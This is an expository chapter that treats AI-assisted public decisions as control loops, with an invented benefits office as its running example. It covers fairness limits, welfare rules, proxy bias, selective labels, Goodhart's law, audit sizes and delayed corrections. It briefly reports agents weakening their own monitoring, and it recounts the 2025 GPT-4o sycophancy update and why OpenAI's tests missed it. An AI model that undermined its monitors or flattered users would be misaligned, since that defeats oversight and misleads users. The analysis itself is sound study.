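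Argyris's improved thermostat would still have a higher goal, to heat the room economically. Chin and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy, in which day-to-day goals serve medium-term goals, which serve long-term strategy, which serves ideals. People can revise a lower goal by asking whether it serves the one above. This method works less well for a benefits office, because claimants and taxpayers may also disagree about the ideals.

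### From a value to a limit

Basir proposes a procedure for turning a value into something a controller can enforce. The main example is fairness in hospital triage, where staff decide which patients to treat first. The designer splits fairness into parts: equal access, similar error rates across groups, and no disproportionate harm to groups at high risk. Each part then needs a measurable indicator. For error rates, one indicator is the false-negative rate (FNR), which in triage is the share of urgent patients whom the system classes as not urgent. Finally, the designer turns the indicator into a constraint on every pair of groups *i* and *j*:

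|FNR*ᵢ* − FNR*ⱼ*| ≤ ε

If the system misses 6% of urgent patients in one group and 10% in another, the gap is 4 percentage points. A limit (ε) of 5 points allows this gap, but a limit of 3 does not. Somebody has to choose ε, because no calculation produces it.

This translation is the first of the six layers in Basir's stack.

| Layer | Task | Possible use in the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Value grounding | Turn values into indicators and limits | A limit on the gap in wrongful denials between groups |
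| 2. Impact modelling | Find vulnerable groups and harmful feedback | A study of whether people stop claiming after a wrongful denial |
| 3. Design-time safeguards | Build the limits into the model and the workflow | A rule that sends uncertain cases to an official |
| 4. Behavioural feedback | Observe how people use the system and adjust the interface | A warning when an official accepts every recommendation |
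| 5. Continuous auditing | Check the limits after launch and trigger corrections | A monthly recheck of some denials |
| 6. Governance | Set limits, respond to alerts and settle disputes | A board that can restore the previous model |

The sixth layer is the supervisory controller. A governance board approves the limits, reviews audits and can order the model rolled back to an earlier version. A stakeholder council reports harms and advises on values, other officers handle legal compliance and appeals, and an engineer carries out the decisions. The board acts more slowly than the lower layers. When the system breaks a limit, the preferred correction is the smallest that brings it back within bounds, taking into account burdens such as staff workload.

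In Basir's formula, the board's decisions add "new or revised constraints" to the existing set, and nothing removes the old ones. Taken literally, the formula lets the board tighten a limit but never relax it, because the stricter version stays in force. This is probably a notation error, but anyone who builds such a system needs a rule for removing old limits.

Basir's case studies cover hospital triage, cooperating autonomous vehicles and a government system that decides eligibility for housing and benefits. They show that designers can describe quite different systems in the same vocabulary. The eligibility case, for example, includes explanations for applicants, appeals and reversible decisions. None of the three covers all six layers, but a separate worked example on triage does. In that example, monitoring detects worse performance for one group and growing reliance on the machine,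 and the board orders stricter thresholds, retraining and a partial return to the old model.

The case studies contain no data from a running system, so they do not test whether auditors would notice a breach in time or whether the board's remedy would work. A sample scorecard lists four thresholds, including a score of at least 0.80 for autonomy, but its status column is empty. Basir leaves implementation and evaluation to future work and does not claim to guarantee formally that a system will stay within its limits.

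### Adding up gains and losses

Many settings may respect a limit, and the controller needs a rule for choosing among them. Hall and colleagues take such rules from welfare economics. Their designer first describes how each person's loss depends on the outcome, and then decides which comparisons between people are justified. That decision narrows the choice of rule for combining the losses into one number, which the controller minimises. They discuss three main rules:

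- Add up the losses. This assumes that a unit of loss counts the same whoever bears it.
- Make the largest loss as small as possible, an approach associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The designer only has to know who is worst off, not by how much.
- Multiply together everyone's improvements over an agreed bad outcome and choose the largest product. This rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, needs no common scale, because doubling the units in which one person measures gains does not change which option wins.

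A small example shows how much the outcome depends on the rule. Suppose the invented office serves two groups with equal numbers of entitled people. Each month it wrongly denies 10 people with steady wages and 30 with irregular incomes. Officials have 40 hours to recheck denials before the letters go out. Preventing one wrongful denial takes four hours of rechecking for people with steady wages, whose files are simple, and eight hours for people with irregular incomes. The figures below are monthly averages, and the product rule measures improvement over having no rechecks.

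| Rule (invented office) | Hours on steady / irregular | Wrongful denials, steady / irregular | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rechecks | 0 / 0 | 10 / 30 | 40 |
| Smallest sum | 40 / 0 | 0 / 30 | 30 |
| Largest product | 20 / 20 | 5 / 27.5 | 32.5 |
| Best for the worst-off group | 0 / 40 | 10 / 25 | 35 |

The staff, the files and the measurements are the same in each case. The sum rule doesn't help people with irregular incomes, because their files are slow to process. The worst-off rule helps them but results in five more wrongful denials overall. A manager who instructs the software to "minimise wrongful denials" has chosen the sum rule, perhaps without realising there was a choice.

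A limit like Basir's leads to another setting. If the gap between the groups may not exceed 18 wrongful denials, the smallest possible total is 34, with 8 hours of rechecks for steady wages and 32 for irregular incomes. But the office could also meet the limit without any rechecks, by wrongly denying two more people with steady wages. Hall and colleagues describe the same flaw in common measures of inequality. The Gini index, for example, ranks losses of 3 and 3 above losses of 1 and 2, although both people lose more. A limit on the gap therefore also needs a ceiling on each group's error rate.

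In a simulation by Hall and colleagues, a server divides transmission power among three people watching video. The sum rule gives the power to those who use it most efficiently and leaves the others with too little. The worst-off rule equalizes frame rates as far as possible, however much power that wastes.

Controllers that decide repeatedly also have to combine losses over time. Hall and colleagues imagine a task that gives one person a loss of 10 if they do it alone, or two people a loss of 8 each if they share it. On any single day, under the worst-off rule, they share it. But splitting the loss equally every day gives each person a total loss of 16 over two days, while taking turns gives each only 10.

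Taking turns works only if the same people come back and their turn arrives. The second condition can fail in model predictive control, which carries out only the first step of each plan before planning again. In a simulation of household energy use, a plan under the worst-off rule gave one household no grid energy at first and compensated it later. Because the controller keeps replanning, that compensation might never arrive. When Hall and colleagues reduced the capacity of a power line, the household with the largest increase in costs did even worse under the worst-off rule than under the sum rule. A controller can therefore follow a fair-looking rule at every step and still produce an unfair result. The general conditions for preventing this remain an open problem.

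Hall and colleagues argue that repetition and feedback make any single bad allocation less serious, because the controller can correct it later. This is reasonable for bandwidth or spare buses, but much less so for the invented office, where paying someone else correctly next month does not help a claimant who has already missed the rent.

### The dispute over values as constraints

Choosing a row of that table is a political decision, even if it looks like a technical setting. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematics cannot settle such decisions. They distinguish uncertainty, where an answer exists and a system could learn it, from indeterminacy, where people have not agreed on a standard. With more data, the invented office could learn how many hours it takes to prevent a wrongful denial, but not whether helping the worse-off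 group justifies five more wrongful denials.

Dobbe and colleagues take the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the options differ in kind and neither is better, yet they are not equal. Chang had a single decision-maker in mind, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups with different interests and unequal power, which makes hard choices political. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) reports Chang's proposal that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. That could help with a single doubtful claim, but someone still has to decide how to divide the rechecking hours before officials open the first file.

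Basir's stack is open to several criticisms. It contains two formulas for autonomy. One counts how many of a user's actions are forced or irreversible, and the other counts how many decisions the system makes without meaningful human review or a chance to contest them. If the invented office had officials review more denials, the second score could rise even though claimants had no more choice than before. The limit on error gaps protects only listed groups, so an office that does not record disability cannot detect a gap for disabled claimants. The people affected sit on an advisory council, but the board makes the decisions.

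Basir replies that constraints make trade-offs visible, so people can negotiate them and hold someone responsible. This is persuasive because, without a written rule, officials still decide which files to recheck, perhaps by picking the quick ones, and claimants cannot challenge an unwritten habit. Even the two formulas for autonomy partly support this reply, because any reader can compare them and object.

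Hall and colleagues also suggest publishing the chosen rule with the reason for it. The invented office might announce that it spends all 40 hours on people with irregular incomes because they suffer most of the wrongful denials, and that it accepts five more wrongful denials in total as a result. Claimants and taxpayers could challenge that statement far more easily than a line of code.

Dobbe and colleagues want more feedback, in the form of dissent, which they treat as a sign that the specification itself may be wrong. They ask developers to provide channels for dissent when defining the problem, choosing what the model represents, deciding what to optimise and putting the system to use. People should be able to speak up or leave, and not building the system should remain an option if no agreement emerges. Claimants can hardly leave the only benefits office there is, so being able to speak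 up matters more to them.

The objection therefore shows that a constraint does not settle a question of value, but it is not a good reason to leave limits unwritten. The people affected by an explicit limit can challenge it only if they can find it and understand what it omits, and if someone with the power to change it must answer them. Basir concedes much of this, warning that without trained auditors and working procedures for appeal and rollback, oversight may decline into "symbolic compliance".

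Neither side has shown how often publishing limits leads to a successful challenge. Dobbe and colleagues offer a conceptual framework, and Basir's stack is untested. A useful study would compare how often outsiders get a limit changed at offices that publish their limits and at offices that do not.

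## Measuring social outcomes

The hypothetical benefits office cannot enforce a limit of 20 wrongful denials a month because it cannot yet count them. In offices, hospitals and online platforms, the figures used as sensors depend partly on who comes forward and who benefits when the figures look good.

Observability is weak because quite different states of the process can produce the same figures. This happens in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

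### Spending in place of need

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the outcome that matters. One of the best-documented failures of a proxy comes from American hospitals, which use commercial software to find patients with complex needs for programmes of extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used example of this software. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need.

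The study used the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, kidney failure and high blood pressure than White patients with the same score.

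Checking the program's cost predictions against actual costs would have revealed almost no problem. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they had less access to care. A sicker Black patient and a healthier White patient could therefore receive the same score.

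To estimate the effect, the team simulated a programme that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted costs and 26.7% in the model that predicted chronic conditions. Both models identified expensive patients and ill patients reasonably well, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed how much the choice of what to predict affected the Black share of the highest-risk group.

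Human review did little to correct the low enrollment of Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if they had picked the patients with the most predicted illness in each band.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the case as a well-known example of label bias, the error of training a model on a distorted proxy for the true outcome. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), the developers were explicitly worried about bias but still overlooked what their proxy concealed. A bias check that treats the proxy as the true outcome will pass a program like this one. The invented office would make the same mistake if it tested its model for fairness by checking whether it correctly predicts which claims officials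 deny.

### Outcomes seen only for some people

Even a sound measure gives no information about people to whom it isn't applied. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for cases where an earlier decision determines whose outcomes become known. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can learn whether a defendant the judge kept in jail would have returned to court. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that doctors establish a definite diagnosis only for patients they send for the definitive test, which can distort estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy.

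Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and they often require doctors to get approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partially denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of these denials, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

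Appeals reversed roughly 380,000 denials, or 9% of the total. Nobody reviewed the 3.6 million denials that drew no appeal. Assuming every reversal corrected an error, insurers were wrong in anywhere from 9% of denials, if all the unreviewed ones were sound, to 98%, if none were. The appeals alone cannot narrow that range. Applying the 80.7% reversal rate among appealed denials to all denials would be a guess, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Even the 9% is uncertain, because KFF notes that some reversals may reflect missing paperwork rather than a bad decision.

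Publishing more figures can still leave outcomes unclear. Since 2026, US rules have required many insurers to publish the percentage of appeals that succeed, but not the number of appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that an insurer reporting 0% does not have to say whether every appeal failed or nobody appealed.

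Missing outcomes do more harm when a model learns from the cases it selected. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example that can be pictured as a lender. Every applicant would repay, but only one in ten has a certain favourable mark on file. The lender's model has a single weight, between zero and some maximum, that sets how much having the mark counts for an applicant and lacking it counts against them. With any weight above zero, the lender accepts only people with the mark, sees all of them repay and retrains the weight to its maximum. Data on all applicants would have set the weight to zero, because people without the mark would repay too. Since no applicant's behaviour changed, the missing outcomes alone moved the weight as far as possible from its correct value.

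Their remedy is to admit ignorance in numbers. For each rejected person, the lender states the lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment, and trains the model against the worse case. For a standard linear model, they show that the error in one round of retraining cannot exceed a constant multiplied by

(share of people whose outcome is unknown) × (average width of the plausible range for them).

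In lending simulations, this method performed almost as well as a model that had everyone's outcomes. The formula also gives a manager two options, observing more people or finding evidence that narrows the range. In the invented office, officials examine the 600 flagged claims but not the other 9,400. If the supplier retrains the model only on the officials' findings, the training data will contain no evidence about the kinds of invalid claims that the model has never flagged. Checking a few randomly chosen unflagged claims each month would provide some.

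### Reports that depend on who complains

Some organisations have no measurements until a member of the public contacts them. New York's 311 service receives over three million reports a year about fallen trees, broken heating and similar problems. A district with few reports may have few problems, or its residents may seldom report them.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate the two by using duplicate reports. The first report of a fallen tree proves that there is a fallen tree. Any further reports before an inspector arrives show how readily people in that district report one. The reporting rate, λ, is then

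λ = (number of further reports) ÷ (total time between the first report and the inspection).

If reports arrive at a steady average rate λ, the average time between a tree falling and the first report is 1/λ. Suppose inspectors in one district took a total of 500 days to reach 50 trees, and residents sent in 100 further reports during that time. The rate is 0.2 reports a day, so a fallen tree there goes unreported for an average of five days. If another district had 33 further reports in the same total time, the average would be about 15 days.

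Liu and colleagues found that, for the same type of incident, residents of downtown Manhattan reported street-tree problems about three times as quickly as residents of Queens. Across the city, reporting was faster in places that were denser, richer and whiter and had more graduates. The team checked its estimates against data from storms, since it is roughly known when trees fell, and worked with the city's parks department to put the estimates to use.

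The pattern extends beyond trees to housing. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared residential buildings in similar physical condition and found tenants who seldom or never used 311, even when they had no heat or hot water. Income, household type and command of English were all factors. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) concludes that when AI sorts complaints, a fairness rule that matches each neighbourhood's service to its volume of complaints carries the inequality in reporting over into service, unless someone corrects the data first.

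Duplicate reports are harder to find in the invented office, because a wrongful denial usually has one victim, while many people can report the same tree. The managers could compare two channels instead. Suppose the telephone staff pass on complaints, officials confirm 50 of them as wrongful denials, and 10 of those 50 people also win an appeal. This suggests that about a fifth of wrongly denied people win appeals, so 20 successful appeals in total would suggest about 100 wrongful denials. The estimate is probably too low, because people who telephone are also more likely to appeal, and it misses anyone who would never do either.

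### Measures that people learn to game

A measure can also become inaccurate once someone starts to use it. This effect is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more heavily officials rely on a social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to track.

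Campbell's examples show both kinds of damage. Soviet nail factories made large nails when planners judged them by the weight of their output, and small nails when planners judged them by the number. In Vietnam, the American military replaced inflated estimates of enemy casualties with a count of bodies left on the battlefield, which was meant to be conservative and easy to verify. Commanders then used the count to rate their units, so having bodies to count became a goal in itself, and Campbell saw this as a cause of the massacre at My Lai. A measure that is harder to fake can still lead to harm if people can raise the true figure by doing something terrible.

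The harm from optimising a proxy depends on how strongly people optimise it and on where extreme scores come from. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a proxy as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and considers an optimiser that accepts only the highest scores. It reports that the proxy stays useful if extreme scores mostly reflect extreme success at the goal. If the discrepancy produces more extreme values than the goal does, the proxy gradually becomes useless, and in the worst case further optimisation makes the true outcome worse.

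Suppose the managers of the invented office rate officials by the number of claims they close in a day. An official who closes 15 may well be more skilled than one who closes 10, but one who closes 60 has probably stopped reading the files. A bonus for whoever closes the most would therefore reward carelessness, while a mild expectation of at least 10 a day might do little harm.

Gaming also undoes earlier work on observability. Managers may have learned from careful studies how a measure relates to the outcome, but those studies date from a time when nobody had a reason to influence the measure. The process may even alter the sensor. *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of the system that monitors them for misbehaviour.

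### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An organisation can have several sensors and still miss a problem. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how the company came to release the update despite its measurements.

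OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

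OpenAI believes this signal and other changes, including fresher data and updates to the model's memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining the flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

OpenAI then tested the combined model offline, using prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

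Some expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it at length, felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the good figures rather than these impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

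The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, and then tested whether users approved. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company similarly said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The offline tests could not make up for this because they had the same gap.

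Suppose three checks each miss a given fault one time in five. If they miss it for unrelated reasons, all three miss it together one time in 125. If they miss it for the same reason, all three miss it one time in five, and the second and third checks add confidence without detecting anything more. Before paying for another sensor, a manager should therefore ask which faults it would detect that the existing ones cannot.

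Only the testers' judgment had a different weakness from the other checks. That does not mean their unease should always have stopped a release. OpenAI did not report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, and hindsight may make this warning look clearer than it was. The company responded by adding tests for sycophancy and committing to block a release over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

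That commitment matters more than an invitation to speak up. Kroll and colleagues argue that a warning changes the outcome only if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive and does not reopen the argument each time. In one of their examples, Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a stress test that rising interest rates would endanger the bank. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. In the invented office, a useful rule might be that if three telephone operators report the same kind of wrongful denial within a week, an official must immediately recheck 50 denials of that kind.

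### How many audits it takes

An audit in which officials recheck a random sample of denied claims avoids several of these problems, if the officials do not see the earlier decision or the model's recommendation. However, a small sample can give misleading results by chance.

Suppose the invented office has improved until only 2% of its denials are wrongful, or 6 of the 300 it issues each month. Then a faulty update doubles the rate to 4%. The office audits 100 denials a month, so the auditors should find about two wrongful ones before the update and about four after it. But a single month's result is weak evidence of whether the rate has changed, because they would find four or more in about one month in seven at the old rate, and two or fewer in almost one month in four at the new rate.

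The managers have to decide how many mistakes of each kind they can accept. Suppose they tolerate a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of noticing a real rise to 4%. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test, because it looks only for a rise, with 80% power. The number of audits is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

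The square roots describe how much a single audit's result varies at the old and new rates. The multipliers 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. In 390 audits, the managers would expect about 8 wrongful denials at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and they would raise the alarm at 13.

At 100 audits a month, that takes almost four months. Auditing avoids the wait for the tribunal, but noise in the audit results causes a delay of the same length, and the longer the delay, the more gently the managers must correct. During those months the office issues 1,200 denials, of which about 48 are wrongful, twice as many as before the update.

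The size of the change makes an enormous difference, because the formula squares it.

| Rise in wrongful denials (invented office) | Audits needed | Time at 100 audits a month |
|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 3% | About 1,400 | 14 months |
| From 2% to 4% | About 390 | 4 months |
| From 2% to 10% | About 40 | Under 2 weeks |

A modest audit can thus detect serious faults well, but not gradual decline. Adding auditors helps only up to a point. Even if the office rechecked all 300 denials every month, it would need about 40 days to notice the rise from 2% to 4%, because wrongful denials are so rare that chance variation in their monthly number can hide the increase.

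The calculation also assumes that auditors make no mistakes. Suppose they find every wrongful denial but also misjudge 1% of the sound ones. At the old rate of wrongful denials, a third of the errors they report would then be false, and detecting the rise would take about 545 audits. If the managers also rerun the test every month as results come in, the false alarm rate will exceed the 5% they planned for. The office should use a sequential test, which is designed for repeated looks at the data.

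### Choosing a set of sensors

Audits cannot do everything, so the office needs other sources as well.

| Sensor | What it adds in the invented office | What it misses or distorts | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | A rate of wrongful denials that does not depend on complaints | Mistakes that auditors and officials share; people who never claimed | Days for a large fault, months for a small one |
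| Independent channel, such as telephone staff or advice charities | Early warning, and kinds of error that nobody expected | People who stay silent | Days |
| Outcome follow-up | Whether denied claimants later fell into debt or lost their homes | Which hardships the denial caused | Months or years |
| Survey | The experience of people who gave up or never applied | People who do not reply or do not remember accurately | Weeks or months |
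| Incident database | Faults that other offices have already met | How common the faults are | Depends on when others report |

The random audit should come first, because it is the only one of the five that gives an error rate with a margin of error the managers can calculate. But auditors who learned the rules from the same manual as the officials will repeat its mistakes, so an outside body should decide some of the sampled cases again. Medicare Advantage does something similar, automatically sending a case to an independent reviewer if an insurer upholds its own denial on appeal. This review may also improve the process it measures. According to KFF, the US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of independent review may lead insurers to examine appeals more carefully.

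Follow-up is slow, but it can expose a bad proxy, which an audit of procedure cannot. An auditor who checked only whether the hospital software predicted costs correctly would have approved it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by linking the software's scores to diagnoses and laboratory results. The invented office could check each year, with suitable privacy protections, whether people it denied later sought emergency help. Debt and illness have many causes, so the office would need to compare these people with similar people whose claims it approved.

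Surveys are useful where they disagree with official figures. Large insurers' median response time for standard requests in 2025 was about one day. In a KFF poll that July, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed their care in the past two years. Both can be true, because the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and the poll covered a longer period and more kinds of delay. The disagreement gives an investigator reason to ask for the slowest cases. Campbell expected local groups to campaign to influence survey answers, as they do to win votes, once a survey affected decisions, so an office should be wary of turning survey results into a target.

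Incident databases, in which many organisations record their failures, have the same fault as New York's complaint line, since a rising count may mean more failures or more willingness to report them. Compulsory reporting reduces this ambiguity. The databases are most useful as lists of things to test for. Another developer who read OpenAI's 2025 account of sycophancy could have added a test for it the same week, without knowing how common the problem was.

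Campbell, like many others, thought that several imperfect indicators together would be harder to corrupt than one, though he noted that another researcher doubted it. The GPT-4o case suggests that both were partly right, since more indicators help only if they fail for different reasons and are not all under the same pressure. Campbell also noticed who tended to uncover the corruption, such as the outside evaluator in Texarkana, where a schools programme paid contractors by results. If the ministry promoted the invented office's managers for low audit figures, the managers would have a reason to appoint lenient auditors. The auditors should therefore answer to someone whose career does not depend on the result.

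## Acting on late and noisy measurements

Managers can overcorrect when an accurate measurement arrives late. Suppose the managers of the invented benefits office learn in May that they denied too many claims in January, and they relax the model's threshold. In June, July and August they receive figures for February, March and April, which look just as bad, so they relax it three more times before seeing any effect of the first change. The delay limits how strongly they can safely react, and in a simple case they can calculate that limit.

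### A correction that makes things worse

Suppose parliament relaxes the rules in January, so that only 200 of the office's 300 monthly denials are still justified. The error is then 100 denials too many. A negative error would mean too few denials, with the office paying invalid claims. Each month the managers move the threshold far enough to remove a fraction *k* of the error they have just measured, which is the error of *d* months ago. Earlier corrections stay in place, so

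next error = present error − *k* × (error *d* months ago)

With no delay and *k* = 0.5, the error would halve every month. Because the office has a four-month delay, the error does not start to fall until June, and its course after that depends on *k*.

| Months after the change (invented office) | *k* = 0.08 | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
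| 8 | 68 | 20 | −60 |
| 12 | 40 | −36 | −124 |
| 16 | 22 | −31 | 42 |
| 20 | 11 | −1 | 160 |
| 24 | 6 | 15 | −9 |
| 28 | 3 | 9 | −194 |

At *k* = 0.2, the office reaches the right number of denials in month 9. But the managers' latest figure comes from month 5 and shows 80 denials too many, so they continue to relax the threshold and end up with 40 too few. The swings then fade, whereas at *k* = 0.4 they grow. In the third year at *k* = 0.4, the monthly errors add up to about 1,410 (counting both excess and missing denials), compared with 1,200 if the managers had never changed the threshold.

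### Where the limits lie

Suppose the error is multiplying by the same factor *r* every month. Putting this into the rule gives *k* = *r*^*d* × (1 − *r*). The error shrinks without changing sign only if *r* lies between 0 and 1. In that range the right-hand side is largest when *r* = *d*/(*d* + 1), so a decline without swings requires

*k* ≤ *d*^*d* / (*d* + 1)^(*d* + 1)

*New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) cites this as the exact condition for avoiding oscillation.

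A larger *k* produces swings, and at a certain value they neither fade nor grow. The error then follows a steady wave. A wave with a period of *P* months changes in one month by at most 2 sin(π/*P*) times its height, while the managers' corrections are at most *k* times its height, so the two must be equal. They also coincide in time only if *P* = 4*d* + 2, which is 18 months for the office. The error therefore dies out only if

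*k* < 2 sin(π / (2(2*d* + 1)))

| Delay in months | Error dies out if *k* is below | No swings if *k* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Wiener's limit of 1 applies to a loop in which each correction acts once and disappears. The office's threshold stays where the managers set it, so corrections accumulate and the limit falls as the delay grows.

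*Optimality and Sustainability of Delayed Impulsive Harvesting* (Lawson and Braverman, 2022) uses an equivalent form of the second limit to study hunting and fishing quotas based on old population counts. In the model, delay does not reduce the largest possible catch, but it can make that catch unsustainable. A quota based on an old, high count can wipe out the population in a single harvest.

The formulas assume a fixed delay and a threshold that works exactly as the managers expect. Few offices have either, so the managers should stay well away from 0.35.

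### Noisy figures and uncertain effects

Measurements also vary by chance, and managers who react to every variation transfer it to the threshold. Suppose there is no delay and the true error starts at zero. If the managers correct a fraction *k* of the measured error every month, the standard deviation of the true error will approach √(*k*/(2 − *k*)) times that of the measurement noise. The true error will therefore come to vary as much as the noise if they correct the full measured error, and a third as much if they correct a fifth of it.

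The effect of an action may be uncertain too. The American economist William Brainard showed in 1967 that this calls for a weaker action, and the Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (1999) explains his argument for interest rates. A policymaker wants to minimise the expected square of the remaining error. Uncertainty that no action affects, such as next year's oil price, makes no difference to the best choice. Uncertainty about the effect of the action does, because a larger action makes the outcome less predictable. The best action is

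(error ÷ average effect) × 1 ÷ (1 + *v*²)

where *v* is the standard deviation of the effect divided by its average. Suppose that moving the invented office's threshold by one notch removes 10 denials on average and the error is 100. If the managers were certain of the effect, they would move it 10 notches. If the standard deviation is also 10, *v* is 1 and they should move it only 5. Moving it 10 notches would remove the error on average, but with a standard deviation of 100, so the expected squared error would be 10,000. Moving it 5 leaves an average error of 50 with a standard deviation of 50, and the expected squared error is 5,000.

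Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, put the idea more simply in 2019: "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* finds that gradual adjustment is also best when decisions are repeated.

Uncertainty about an adjustment's effect is more dangerous when there is also a delay. Managers who aim for *k* = 0.2 will get 0.4 if each notch removes twice as many denials as they think. The swings will then grow, although the managers calculated that they would fade.

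*The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) stresses that Brainard's rule depends on the uncertain quantities being independent of one another. If a threshold change worked best in the months when the error was largest, a stronger reaction could be right.

### What economists and beer sellers found

Economists met these problems decades before anyone built a model to flag benefit claims. Bill Phillips, an engineer who had become an economist at the London School of Economics, applied control theory to government spending in *Stabilisation Policy in a Closed Economy* (1954). He compared three ways of correcting a fall in output, in models where both production and policy took time to respond:

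- Proportional correction depends on the present error. It reduces the error but never removes it. In the simplest version, if people spend three quarters of any extra income, a fall of 1 in spending eventually reduces output by 4. A government that adds 0.5 of demand for every 1 of lost output reduces the loss to about 1.3.
- Integral correction accumulates for as long as an error remains. It can remove the error completely, but it tends to cause cycles.
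- Derivative correction depends on how fast the error is changing, and it dampens the cycles.

The office's rule is an integral correction, which is why it can bring the error to zero and why it overshoots. Adding a derivative correction, which responds to how fast the error is changing, would help only if the managers had good figures, because monthly changes in a small audit are mostly chance. Phillips derived his results from equations, so they showed what could go wrong but not how often it did.

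Milton Friedman doubted that governments could get the timing right. In a formal analysis published in 1953, he treated the policy's effect as a second source of variation added to the economy's own. The variance of the total is

*σ*²(economy) + *σ*²(policy) + 2*r* × *σ*(economy) × *σ*(policy)

where *r* is the correlation between the two. If the policy's effects vary as much as the economy does, the policy reduces the total variation only when *r* is below −0.5. A policy whose timing is unrelated to the economy makes things less stable, however well-meant each decision is.

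Friedman also tried to measure the lag. In *A Program for Monetary Stability* (1960), he reported that across 18 peacetime business cycles since 1870, growth in the money supply peaked an average of 16 months before business activity did, with gaps ranging from 6 to 29 months. This timing does not prove that one caused the other. The range matters even if the average is right, because managers who do not know whether a delay will be two months or eight have to choose a response that is safe even if it is eight.

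Many economists came to share his doubts. In *What Can Stabilization Policy Achieve?* (1978), Robert Gordon described how opinion had shifted sharply within a decade, from widespread faith in active stabilisation to suspicion that it might bring no net benefit.

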